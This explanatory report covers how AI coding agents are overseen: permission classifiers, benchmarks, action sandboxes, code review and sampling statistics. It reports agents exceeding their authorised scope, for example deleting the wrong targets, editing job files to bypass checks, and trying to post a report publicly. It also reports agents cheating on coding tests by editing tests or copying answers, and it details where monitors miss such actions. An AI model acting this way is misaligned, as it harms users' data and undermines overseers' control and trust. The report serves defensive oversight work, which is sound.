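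When the final answer is "block", the agent receives the classifier's reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the refusal. A person gets involved only after repeated refusals, so a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt by the agent and takes none of the user's time.

It matters that flags go to the agent first, because when a person makes the final decision on every flag, the recall of the whole system can't be higher than the person's. Yan tested this arrangement with another group of participants, using a model that allowed 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10, including all 7 bad ones, to the user. The users still approved 46% of the bad actions.

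### What the two stages catch

Anthropic's figures for March 2026 show what each stage contributes:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through about one in nine of the bad actions that the first stage correctly flagged. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, and its 95% range is roughly 9% to 30%.

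Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage flags about 9 of them and 849 harmless actions, so only about one in 90 flagged actions is dangerous. After the second stage, about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones remain blocked, so about two dangerous actions run. A person reviewing all 10,000 actions at 18 seconds each would need 50 hours, at a cost of $5,000. If they caught dangerous actions at the same rate as the testers, they would stop one or two of the 10.

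Using the first stage alone would catch one more of the ten failures but raise about 810 more false alarms. By the formula for making a check more sensitive, that would be worthwhile only if a failure did nearly 800 times as much harm as a false alarm. The second stage is therefore clearly worth using for low-severity failures.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the branch's shared history. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to fix this, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It says people who already review each action carefully may be worse off with the classifier, and that auto mode doesn't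 replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

In August the classifier blocked 89% of the commands in the testers' study, compared with 83% in March. The two figures are weak evidence of improvement because they are for different sets of commands. The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the commands in the August study run. Willison would rather run agents without access to anything they could seriously damage.

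### OpenAI's reviewer and Anthropic's production data

OpenAI's equivalent is Auto-review, a separate agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. It weighs the user's intent, the security policy and the action's likely effect, and gives reasons when it refuses. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions, including unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It refused 99.3% of actions prompted by malicious instructions hidden in material the agent had read. On the hard part of a third test, MonitoringBench, it caught 96.1% of runs, but a run counted as caught if Auto-review would have refused any one of its actions, which is easier than catching each bad action.

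The first two tests used synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous actions. Measuring a miss rate of about 17% to within five percentage points takes roughly 220 failures. If one in 1,000 real actions is a failure, someone would have to review about 220,000 actions to find that many. Synthetic cases avoid that work, but the people who write them decide how obvious the failures are.

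Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests from OpenAI staff. Users had approved these requests themselves, so the remaining 0.9% roughly estimates its false positive rate. But the testers' study suggests that user approval is weak evidence that an action was harmless, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

Anthropic has also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm (level 7 or above on the ten-point scale) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other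 level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in each mode overall. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making manual approval slightly safer. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison agrees with the testers' study, but it is much weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigned people to each mode.

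### Tests with ambiguous requests

Independent researchers have found far higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a test of 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, delete stored files or clean up branches. Each request is vague in some way, and the targets the agent may touch are mixed in with very similar ones it may not. A typical request is to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when other jobs have nearly the same name and some belong to a colleague.

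*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports a larger test in which agents given vague instructions crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Vague requests are therefore a good source of failures for testing a check.

Ji and colleagues ran Claude Code in auto mode and judged each of the 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected an off-limits target, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81%), partly because many actions never reached auto mode's classifier. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, the agent edited the file that recorded the jobs, and auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without checking them. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the bad actions that did reach it and blocked 31.9% of the good ones.

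Small, precise mistakes were the hardest to catch. The miss rate was 94.4% when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide group, though the mix of tasks explains part of that difference. Deleting one wrong branch is easier to mistake for ordinary work than deleting twenty at once. Tasks ended both safely and successfully 29.7% of the time with no check and 32.8% of the time in auto mode.

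Ji and colleagues say their 81% and Anthropic's 17% are not directly comparable, because AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets close together. They also tested one model on synthetic tasks, using the system as it was in April 2026.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, investigated why the checks do so badly on this test. They ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. There was no clear statistical evidence that any of them could distinguish out-of-scope actions from authorised ones. A stronger model didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 in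 24 to 1 in 24, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage, which the product treats as a block. Claude Code also blocked far more authorised actions with this model.

The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the checker about this limit.

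The researchers then added one sentence to each request saying which environment, owner and component it covered, and had the checkers judge the same recorded actions again:

| | Missed before | Missed after | Wrongly blocked before | Wrongly blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which rarely happens when someone just makes a check stricter. In the worked example, where a failure costs $5 and a false alarm $0.25, the change would lower the break-even rate for Claude Code's checker from about 6% to 0.15%. The added sentence also helped the agents themselves. When all three repeated the tasks with it, none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

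These results are close to a best case. The researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct, while a real user would forget some of them.

Some of the remaining errors came from how Codex's reviewer weighs risk. In one run, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, nearly always commenting that the action was reversible or limited in scope. Similarly, when Auto-review let bad actions through in OpenAI's own tests with malicious instructions, it was mostly because they weren't serious enough to block. This may be reasonable for a check meant to prevent disasters, but it means that recall on dangerous actions probably overstates the share of low-severity failures the check will catch.

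### Judging what a command does

Even a checker that knows all the rules can be wrong about what a command will do. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a file in the project defines what it does, so the same command could delete the source code in a badly written project.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPER, which avoids this problem by running each command before deciding whether to approve it. CAPER saves a snapshot of the agent's working environment, runs the command in that environment without network access, and records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which connections it attempted. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay in place. Otherwise, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

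The clearest test used 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file, each paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command. Without the report of effects, the approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, and 17.6% of the dangerous ones still ended in harm. With the report, those rates fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but its classifier ran on a small OpenAI model instead of the Anthropic model it normally uses, so that figure doesn't describe the product as sold.

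On SABER, a more varied set of 682 tasks, 19.7% ended in harm with no approval step, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with CAPER. CAPER's API charges were $0.019 per task, compared with $0.017 when the same model approved actions without the report on their effects. The typical delay was about three seconds either way.

Preventing one harmful outcome on SABER therefore cost about $0.15 in API charges. But every SABER task contains a hazard. If only one task in 1,000 did, each harm prevented would cost nearly $150, far too much to avoid a $5 failure. The agent also completed fewer tasks safely with CAPER (48.6%) than with no approval step (57.4%), because it gave up or stopped to ask more often. If a task is worth even a few dollars, those unfinished tasks cost much more than the model calls.

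CAPER can't undo anything that leaves the snapshot, such as a message to a customer, so it cuts off the network. It also checks only shell commands, and only one run of each, so a script that behaves differently on Fridays could pass a check on a Thursday.

### Why the results differ so much

The same kind of check can miss 10% of failures in one test and 80% in another:

| Test | Product | Bad actions | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
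|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, planted commands | Claude Code | 1,053 | 11% | not measured |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | Claude Code | 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic overeager actions | Codex | not stated | 10% | about 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | Claude Code | 142 | 81% | 20% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier saw | Claude Code | 91 | 70% | 32% |
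| Yang and colleagues, original requests | Claude Code | 24 | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | Codex | 84 | 93% | 10% |

Much of the difference comes from how the researchers obtained the bad actions. The planted commands were designed to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic's 52 real cases include only failures that somebody noticed, and the ones nobody noticed are likely to be the hardest for a model to notice too. The failures in AmPermBench are at the other extreme, and often can't be recognised without a rule that nobody stated.

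The harmless actions differ just as much. Most ordinary tool calls don't come close to doing anything forbidden, so a check can easily approve them, which is why the false positive rate can be as low as 0.4%. In AmPermBench, even the authorised actions delete or restart something that closely resembles a forbidden target. Teams should expect figures closer to Anthropic's if their agents mostly edit code, and closer to AmPermBench's if their agents mostly clean up shared servers.

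The tests also differ in which actions they count. Ji and colleagues' figure of 81% includes actions that never reached the classifier, so it reflects how well the whole system protects the user rather than how accurate the classifier is. OpenAI's documentation notes that Auto-review evaluates only requests to cross a boundary. Yang and colleagues made Codex request approval for changes inside the sandbox as well, so their figure of 93% includes actions that Auto-review doesn't normally check.

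Chance also affects results in the smaller tests. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's checker three times under the original requests, it missed 13, then 10, then 16. The miss rate ranged from 42% to 67%, though neither the product nor the test had changed.

These figures can't be used unchanged in the break-even formula for a different workplace. At the error rates that Ji and colleagues measured for the classifier, checking in the worked example would be worthwhile only if more than about 5% of actions were failures, compared with 0.07% at Anthropic's own rates. A team can get more relevant figures by replaying its own recorded actions through the checker without running them, as Yang and colleagues did, and including some failures that nobody caught at the time.

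## Reviewing finished work, in full or by sample

Reviewing an agent's finished work can still prevent harm if nobody has used the work yet. Coding agents usually submit their work as a proposed change, which doesn't affect the shared project until someone merges it, so there is time to review the whole change first. When the work has already taken effect, as with a changed setting or a sent message, a review can only find the failure, which someone must then repair.

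### Reviewing every code change

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a service that can review every proposed change to a project. Several agents look for bugs in parallel and try to rule out false alarms. The developer then gets a list of what remains, ranked by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

Anthropic built the service because its engineers were each producing three times as much code as a year earlier, and code review had become a bottleneck. Now 54% of changes at the company receive substantive review comments, up from 16%. The service finds something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. It finds something in 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5 issues.

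If a review costs $20 and accounts for the whole rise from 16% to 54%, each additional change with substantive comments costs about $53. The value of that depends on what the comments prevent. One review found that a single changed line would have broken the login system of a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed it. But a review costs far too much if it only finds small failures. In the running example, a session of 200 actions contains 0.2 failures on average, at $5 each, so a $20 review would cost 20 times the expected loss. Even a perfect reviewer would be worth the money only if the average failure cost at least $100.

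The total also depends on how often reviews run. Anthropic lets customers review a change once, after every update or only on request, so reviewing a change with five updates could cost about $100 instead of $20. Customers can set a monthly spending limit, and the service skips reviews once they reach it. Its findings don't block a merge unless the customer sets up a rule for that, so the service prevents harm only when developers act on them.

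By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. Trębacz and colleagues report that it comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and that 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. These percentages only roughly indicate how often the reviewer is right, because an author may ignore a correct comment about a trivial problem or follow a wrong one to avoid arguing. Still, they seem more informative than Anthropic's report that engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, because a developer who finds a comment useless can move on without marking it.

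Trębacz and colleagues also say that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes, though they give no figures. They worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee. If people read code less carefully because a model has already checked it, any bugs it misses matter more.

### When checking costs less than producing

Checking code often takes much less work than writing it, so full review can be practical. An agent writing a change has to find the relevant files, choose between possible designs and get every part right, while a reviewer can show that the change is wrong by finding one case in which it fails.

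Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer different amounts of computation and measured how many known bugs it found. It found a large share of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation that had gone into writing the code. More computation mostly reduced false alarms. The test counted only bugs that people had already identified, so it may understate the benefit of more computation.

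The advantage was smaller for code written by AI, and recall fell faster on that code than on human code as the reviewer's budget shrank. A reviewer with a small budget that does well on human code may therefore do worse on the large volume of code that agents produce.

Checking also takes more work when a reviewer needs to know a lot about the rest of the project. Most earlier attempts at automated review showed the model little more than the changed lines, which was fast but often missed important context. Trębacz and colleagues found that giving a model access to the whole project and letting it run code helped it find more serious bugs with fewer false alarms, though each review took more work. This probably matters most for small changes. The line that would have broken the login system can't have taken long to write, but seeing the problem required understanding how that system worked.

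One way to save money is to let simple rules decide which actions a model looks at. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, compared this with having the model audit every action, using 149 recorded runs, of which 81 were unsafe:

| | Every action audited | Only actions selected by rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |
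| Unsafe runs detected | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs wrongly flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |

Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text, so selective auditing cost about 69% less. It detected seven fewer runs out of 81, a difference that could be partly chance. Its false positive rate is even less certain, because it flagged 24.2% of the safe runs in a separate set.

More than half of the test runs were unsafe, which makes auditing everything look better than it would in ordinary use. If only 1% of runs were unsafe, then even with free tokens, the extra detection would be worth the extra false alarms only when a missed failure did at least 67 times as much harm as a false alarm. The cheaper version is probably better for low-severity failures.

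### How many reviews it takes to see a failure

Reviewing a random sample takes even less work, but someone who reviews 1% of actions can expect to see only about 1% of the failures. The main reason to review a sample is to learn about the other 99% of actions.

Let *q* be the share of items that are bad, where an item can be an action, a session or a finished change. A randomly chosen item is acceptable with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* such items are all acceptable with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

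1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

To have a chance *D* of seeing one, a reviewer needs

*n* = ln(1 − *D*) / ln(1 − *q*)

rounded up to a whole number.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use this calculation to plan a check on people rather than on AI. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of work at an AI company and ask the people responsible for it to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, they must stop developing it, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, until they have fixed this. Like automated code review, the proposal is a response to agents writing code faster than people can read it.

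Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if teams would fail a quarter of these audits, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The calculation is correct, since 1 − 0.75¹⁷ is 99.2%, and 16 audits would fall just short of 99%. A sample this small, which is feasible in three months, is enough because the audits are meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding. If the failure rate were 5%, a 99% chance of finding a failure would require 90 audits.

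AI agents usually fail much less often than that, so the numbers grow quickly:

| Share of items that are bad | Reviews for a 50% chance of seeing one | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of actions. At a failure rate of 0.1%, about 3,000 reviews give a 95% chance of seeing a failure, whether the agent took 1 million actions or 1 billion. The sample can therefore stay the same size as agents do more work, while full review requires checking every additional action.

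### Estimating the failure rate

If *n* random reviews find no failures, the true failure rate *q* is probably below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is the value of *q* at which a sample with no failures would be 5% likely. The chance of such a sample is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and setting that to 0.05 gives a *q* of roughly −ln(0.05)/*n*, where −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3.

If a reviewer checks 3,000 actions and finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is one in 1,000. At that rate, 10 million actions would include about 10,000 failures. The limit holds only if the reviewer notices every failure in the sample. If the reviewer notices only half of them, the limit doubles to one in 500.

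Measuring a low rate takes far more reviews than ruling out a high one. The standard 95% interval around an estimated rate extends about 1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*) in each direction. To make that distance a fraction *e* of the rate itself, a reviewer needs

*n* = (1.96/*e*)² × (1 − *q*)/*q*

For a rate of 1 in 10,000, estimated to within half its value, this is 15.37 × 9,999, or about 154,000 reviews.

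The sample has to be this large because the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many failures turn up, and 154,000 actions would contain only about 15. Estimating the rate to within 20% of its true value takes about 96 failures, and estimating it to within 10% takes 384, however many acceptable actions the reviewer has to read to find them. With only 15 failures, the interval is also lopsided, and a more exact calculation puts the rate between about 0.55 and 1.6 in 10,000.

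At 18 seconds each, 154,000 reviews would take a person 770 hours and cost $77,000 at the earlier price of $0.50 per review. A model that costs $0.002 per action could do them for about $300.

A rough estimate is often enough, though. In the earlier example, *p* was either 0.0003 or 0.004, and it was worth paying up to about $14,000 to find out which. A random sample of 2,000 actions would contain 0.6 failures on average at the lower rate and 8 at the higher one. A team that assumed the higher rate whenever it found three or more failures would be wrong about 2% of the time, and the reviews would cost $1,000 even if a person did them all.

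These calculations assume that the sampled items fail independently, but actions from the same session often fail together. If a reviewer reads *m* actions from each session and the correlation between failures in the same session is ρ, the reviewer needs about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many reviews. With 20 actions per session and a correlation of 0.1, that is 2.9 times as many. It is better to read a few actions from each of many sessions, as long as the reviewer can understand an action without reading everything around it.

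The sample also has to come from the work the estimate is meant to describe. OpenAI raises this concern about WildChat, a collection of conversations that users chose to share. People may be less willing to share sensitive conversations, and they use AI differently now than they did a few years ago, so old public chats may differ from current private ones in which failures they contain and how often. Likewise, a coding agent's failure rate on one team's projects is a poor guide to its rate on another's.

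In tests before release, developers can make rare failures more common on purpose. To estimate how often a small language model behaves harmfully, Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, combined it with a version that had less safety training and showed the same harmful behaviour much more often. They needed 30 times fewer runs than with random sampling. If the reduction carried over, a test that needed 154,000 runs would need about 5,000. But the method requires new runs, so it can't reduce the number of reviews needed for work agents have already done.

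### Correcting for the reviewer's mistakes

Using a model as the reviewer makes large samples cheap, but the share of actions it flags isn't the failure rate. Some flags are false alarms, and some failures go unflagged. If *A* is the share it flags, *r* its recall and *f* its false positive rate, then

*A* = *qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*

Solving for *q* gives

*q* = (*A* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use this result, the Rogan–Gladen formula, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a judge with the error rates of Anthropic's automated check, a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 0.4%, flags 0.5% of actions. The true failure rate is then

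(0.005 − 0.004) / (0.83 − 0.004) ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. Anyone who reported the 0.5% as the failure rate would overstate it fourfold.

When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends heavily on the judge's false positive rate. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 actions, or about 40 flags, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.29% to 0.54%. At the bottom of that interval, the corrected failure rate would be about 0.25%, twice the original estimate. At the top, it would be below zero, so the judge may not have found any real failures. Recall matters much less, since varying it across its 95% interval, from 70% to 91%, only changes the corrected rate from 0.14% to 0.11%.

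Having a person read the flagged actions removes most of this uncertainty. Suppose the judge checks 100,000 random actions and flags 500, and a person confirms that 100 of them are real failures. The false positive rate no longer matters, and the estimated failure rate is 100 / (0.83 × 100,000), again about 0.12%. With 100 confirmed failures, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by about 20% in each direction. The judge costs $200 and the person's time $250. Finding 100 failures by reading random actions without a judge would take more than 80,000 reviews and cost over $40,000.

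This method still needs an estimate of the judge's recall, and reading the flagged actions can't provide one because it doesn't reveal the failures the judge missed. Reading unflagged actions would be slow, since only about one in 5,000 would be a failure. It is more practical to run the judge on failures that people found in other ways or planted deliberately. But the tests of approval checks showed that recall can be much higher on obvious failures than on subtle ones. If the failures used to measure recall are easier to catch than the rest, the true failure rate will be higher than the estimate.

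The formula is more reliable for changes in the failure rate than for its level. If the judge's error rates stay the same, *f* cancels out when you subtract one period from another. Suppose a team corrects a misleading instruction and the share of flagged actions falls from 0.5% to 0.45%. The true failure rate has fallen by 0.0005/0.826, or about 0.06 percentage points, from 0.12% to 0.06%. It has halved, even though the share of flagged actions fell by only a tenth. A sudden change in the kind of work the agents do could change *f* and make the comparison unreliable.

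### Choosing what to review

A random sample consists mostly of acceptable work. At a failure rate of *q*, a reviewer reads an average of 1/*q* items to find the first failure, so if one item in 1,000 fails, the average is 1,000 items. Targeted sampling reduces this number by choosing items that are more likely to be bad.

Users' reactions can help reviewers choose what to read. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Starting with those conversations would roughly halve the reading needed to find each violation. The signal is weak for small failures in agents' work, because users can't get annoyed about a changed setting they haven't noticed.

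OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) chooses material for safety evaluations. It combines reasoning models, which judge well but cost more to run, with logistic classifiers, which are simple statistical models that estimate a probability. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so similar texts get similar numbers. The name suggests that the reasoning model judges some examples, the classifier uses those judgements to find similar ones in a much larger collection, and the process repeats.

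A classifier like this needs some idea of what to look for. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a tool for finding problems that nobody has thought of yet. Hodoscope compares groups of agent runs, such as runs by two models on the same tasks, and looks for actions that are much more common in one group than in the others. It works in several steps:

1. A language model summarises each action in two lines, covering what the agent did and why, and leaves out names specific to the project. Two searches for a function in different projects should get nearly the same summary.
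2. The tool turns each summary into an embedding and places it on a two-dimensional map, where similar actions are close together.
3. For each group, it estimates how densely actions cluster at every point on the map. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups:

   Δ(*x*) = density of this group at *x* − average density of the other groups at *x*

4. It ranks actions for a person to read. Each time, it picks the action with the highest product of two numbers, one that rises with Δ and another that measures the distance to the nearest action already picked. The distance keeps the reviewer from reading fifty near-copies of one action.

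Zhong and colleagues tested the tool on three sets of runs in which agents had cheated on coding tests. They counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching a clear example:

| Test | What the agents did | With Hodoscope | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | Copied the answer from the project's history | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | Edited the tests they were supposed to pass | 4 | 91 |
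| SWE-bench | Looked up the fix in the project's history | 3 | 29 |

The saving ranges from 6-fold to 23-fold. Nobody had known about the problem in Commit0. After its maintainers removed the history, the scores of five models fell, in one case from 50% to 18.8%. An AI judge might have missed such behaviour. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent searching the project history for the answer in SWE-bench, Claude classified the search as routine until they gave it the original problem report.

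Accidental failures would probably be harder to find this way. The cheating formed clusters because some groups did it much more than others. Agents of every kind sometimes delete the wrong branch, so comparing groups may not reveal much. A failure that happens only once or twice may also not form a visible cluster. When Zhong and colleagues removed the comparison between groups, the first example of cheating in ImpossibleBench came after an average of 62 actions instead of 4. Hodoscope is likely to be most useful after a change, such as a new model or new instructions, because reviewers can compare the new runs with the older ones.

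Reviewers can also add the examples they find to an automated judge's instructions, but this doesn't always help. Zhong and colleagues gave several judges six examples of cheating. At a false positive rate of 5%, GPT-4.1's recall rose from 36% to 44%, while the stronger GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%. They suggest that the examples may have led GPT-5.4-mini to focus too narrowly on those patterns.

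### Keeping part of the sample random

Targeted samples find more failures than random ones, but they don't represent all sessions. Suppose an agent has completed 1 million sessions, and users were visibly unhappy in 50,000 of them. Failures occurred in 2% of those sessions and 1% of the others. A team that reviewed only the sessions with unhappy users would estimate a failure rate of 2%, when the true rate is 1.05%. It would also miss most of the failures, since 9,500 of the 10,500 occurred in the other sessions.

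The team can correct this bias by also sampling the other, ordinary sessions and weighting each result by the number of sessions it represents. Suppose it reviews 500 sessions of each kind, so that each reviewed unhappy session represents 100 sessions and each reviewed ordinary session represents 1,900. If the reviews find 10 failures among the unhappy sessions and 5 among the ordinary ones, the estimated total is 10 × 100 + 5 × 1,900 = 10,500, which is correct. But finding one more failure among the ordinary sessions would raise the estimate by 1,900. The fewer ordinary sessions the team reviews, the larger this weight becomes and the more the estimate depends on chance.

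Weighting can't correct for cases that had no chance of selection. Li, Bi and Ding (2026) address this problem in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, where they estimate how well a new agent will perform from an older agent's records. If the new agent often faces situations the old one never met, collecting more of the old agent's records doesn't help. They instead spend a limited budget on extra trials in the situations that the records cover poorly. For a team that samples finished work, the simplest protection is to give every item at least a small chance of selection.

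Reviewing a random share also makes it possible to follow trends. A team that gets better at choosing suspicious sessions will find more failures even when the agent hasn't changed, and may conclude from the count that the agent is getting worse. For this reason, Bodkin and colleagues recommend choosing some audits at random, or at random within each part of the organisation. They also let auditors drop a candidate after a first look, but not if it was part of the random share, because skipping the random cases that looked fine would leave a sample that no longer represents the whole.

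### What to do with a failure in the sample

Reviewing a sample is much better at finding repeated failures than isolated ones. If a reviewer checks a random share *s* of actions, the chance of seeing at least one of *m* failures with the same cause is about 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ. Suppose a wrong folder name in a shared instruction file sends 500 documents to the wrong place. A reviewer who checks a random 1% of actions has a 99.3% chance of seeing at least one of these errors, but only a 1% chance of seeing a mistake that happens once.

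Once somebody knows about the wrong folder name, they can correct the file to prevent further failures. They can also search the full records for that name and move the documents back, including the ones nobody sampled. The search needs no judgement, so ordinary code can do it at almost no cost. Failures without such a clear cause can still be useful as training examples.

A larger sample reduces the damage a shared fault does before anyone notices it. If a reviewer checks a fraction *s* of actions with recall *r*, it catches the first failure after an average of 1/(*sr*) have occurred. At 83% recall, checking 1% of actions means about 120 failures, or $600 of harm at $5 each. Checking 10% reduces that to 12 failures and $60. Over 10 million actions, the larger sample requires 900,000 more model checks and produces about 3,600 more false alarms. This costs an extra $3,600, at $0.002 per check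 and $0.50 for a person to dismiss each false alarm, so the larger sample is worth it only if at least seven such faults arise over those actions. These figures assume prompt review. If the team reads its sample once a week, a fault can continue for days, whatever the sample size.

The prospect of a review may also prevent some failures, at least when people share responsibility for the work. Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to encourage researchers to understand what their agents produce. They cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

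Reviewers who sample finished work find failures too late to stop them. If a reviewer reads 1% of an agent's emails and finds one that sent a customer's file to the wrong address, that file has already gone, and so have any files misdirected in the emails nobody read.

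## Limiting the damage one failure can do

A failure that nobody catches in time does less harm if the agent couldn't reach anything valuable or if someone can undo its changes. In the expected loss *pL*, containment mostly lowers *L*, the average loss from one failure.

Suppose somebody asks an agent to delete old test images. It should remove the folder "photos-test", but it removes "photos" instead. Rebuilding "photos" takes an hour, which costs $50. The cost of this mistake under containment depends on where the folder is and which limits apply.

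### Sandboxes

A sandbox relies on the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files or use the network. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes how this works in Codex:

1. The user picks a mode. In the usual one, the agent can edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there. A stricter mode only lets it read files, and a third removes the limits.
2. When the agent runs a command, the operating system applies the limits to it and to any other program that the command starts.
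3. If one of these programs tries to change a file outside the folder or reach a forbidden network address, the operating system refuses and returns an error.
4. The agent can then try something else or ask for approval to go outside the sandbox.

If "photos" is outside the project folder, a sandbox makes the mistaken deletion fail, so the mistake wastes a few seconds instead of costing $50. The sandbox lowers *L* but not *p*, because the agent still makes the mistake. If half of all wrong deletions were aimed outside the project folder, a sandbox would cut the average loss from them by about half. It doesn't protect a "photos" folder inside the project, because the agent needs to be able to delete files there.

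Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a similar system for Claude Code that limits both file and network access. Limits on files alone don't protect anything stored elsewhere, so an agent could still delete the photos from a server or publish them. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to post it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked the post, but a network limit could have blocked it without any need to judge the action. Limits on the network alone would leave every other folder on the computer exposed. They might not keep data private either, because an agent could copy a file into a folder that another program uploads automatically.

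*Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex has a built-in sandbox, Claude Code has one that users must turn on, and OpenCode has none. Codex also makes a project's git history folder read-only, even when the agent can edit everything around it. A command that wipes the project's files therefore leaves the saved versions intact. The drawback is that the agent needs permission to save a new version, because that also writes to the folder.

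Sandboxes also reduce permission prompts, since users don't need to approve routine commands that can't do much damage. *Aegis OS* (2026) combines a sandbox with separate working copies of the project. Across 28,087 tool calls in 52 real coding sessions, it cut confirmation prompts by 90.7% to 97.9%. For a developer who used to see 100 prompts a day and spent 18 seconds on each, that would save nearly half an hour a day.

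This figure measures how much attention the system saved, not how much harm it prevented. Turning off every prompt and removing the sandbox would cut prompts by 100% but make the system less safe. Because approval fatigue affected Anthropic's testers, fewer prompts could still improve safety indirectly if people read the remaining ones more carefully. The prompt count doesn't measure whether they do.

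### Narrow permissions

Suppose the photos are in online storage. The network limit has to let the agent reach the storage service to delete the test images, and it can't protect "photos" because both folders are at the same address. If the agent's access key can delete anything, the agent deletes "photos" and the loss is $50. If the key can delete only from "photos-test", the service rejects the request and the mistake costs almost nothing.

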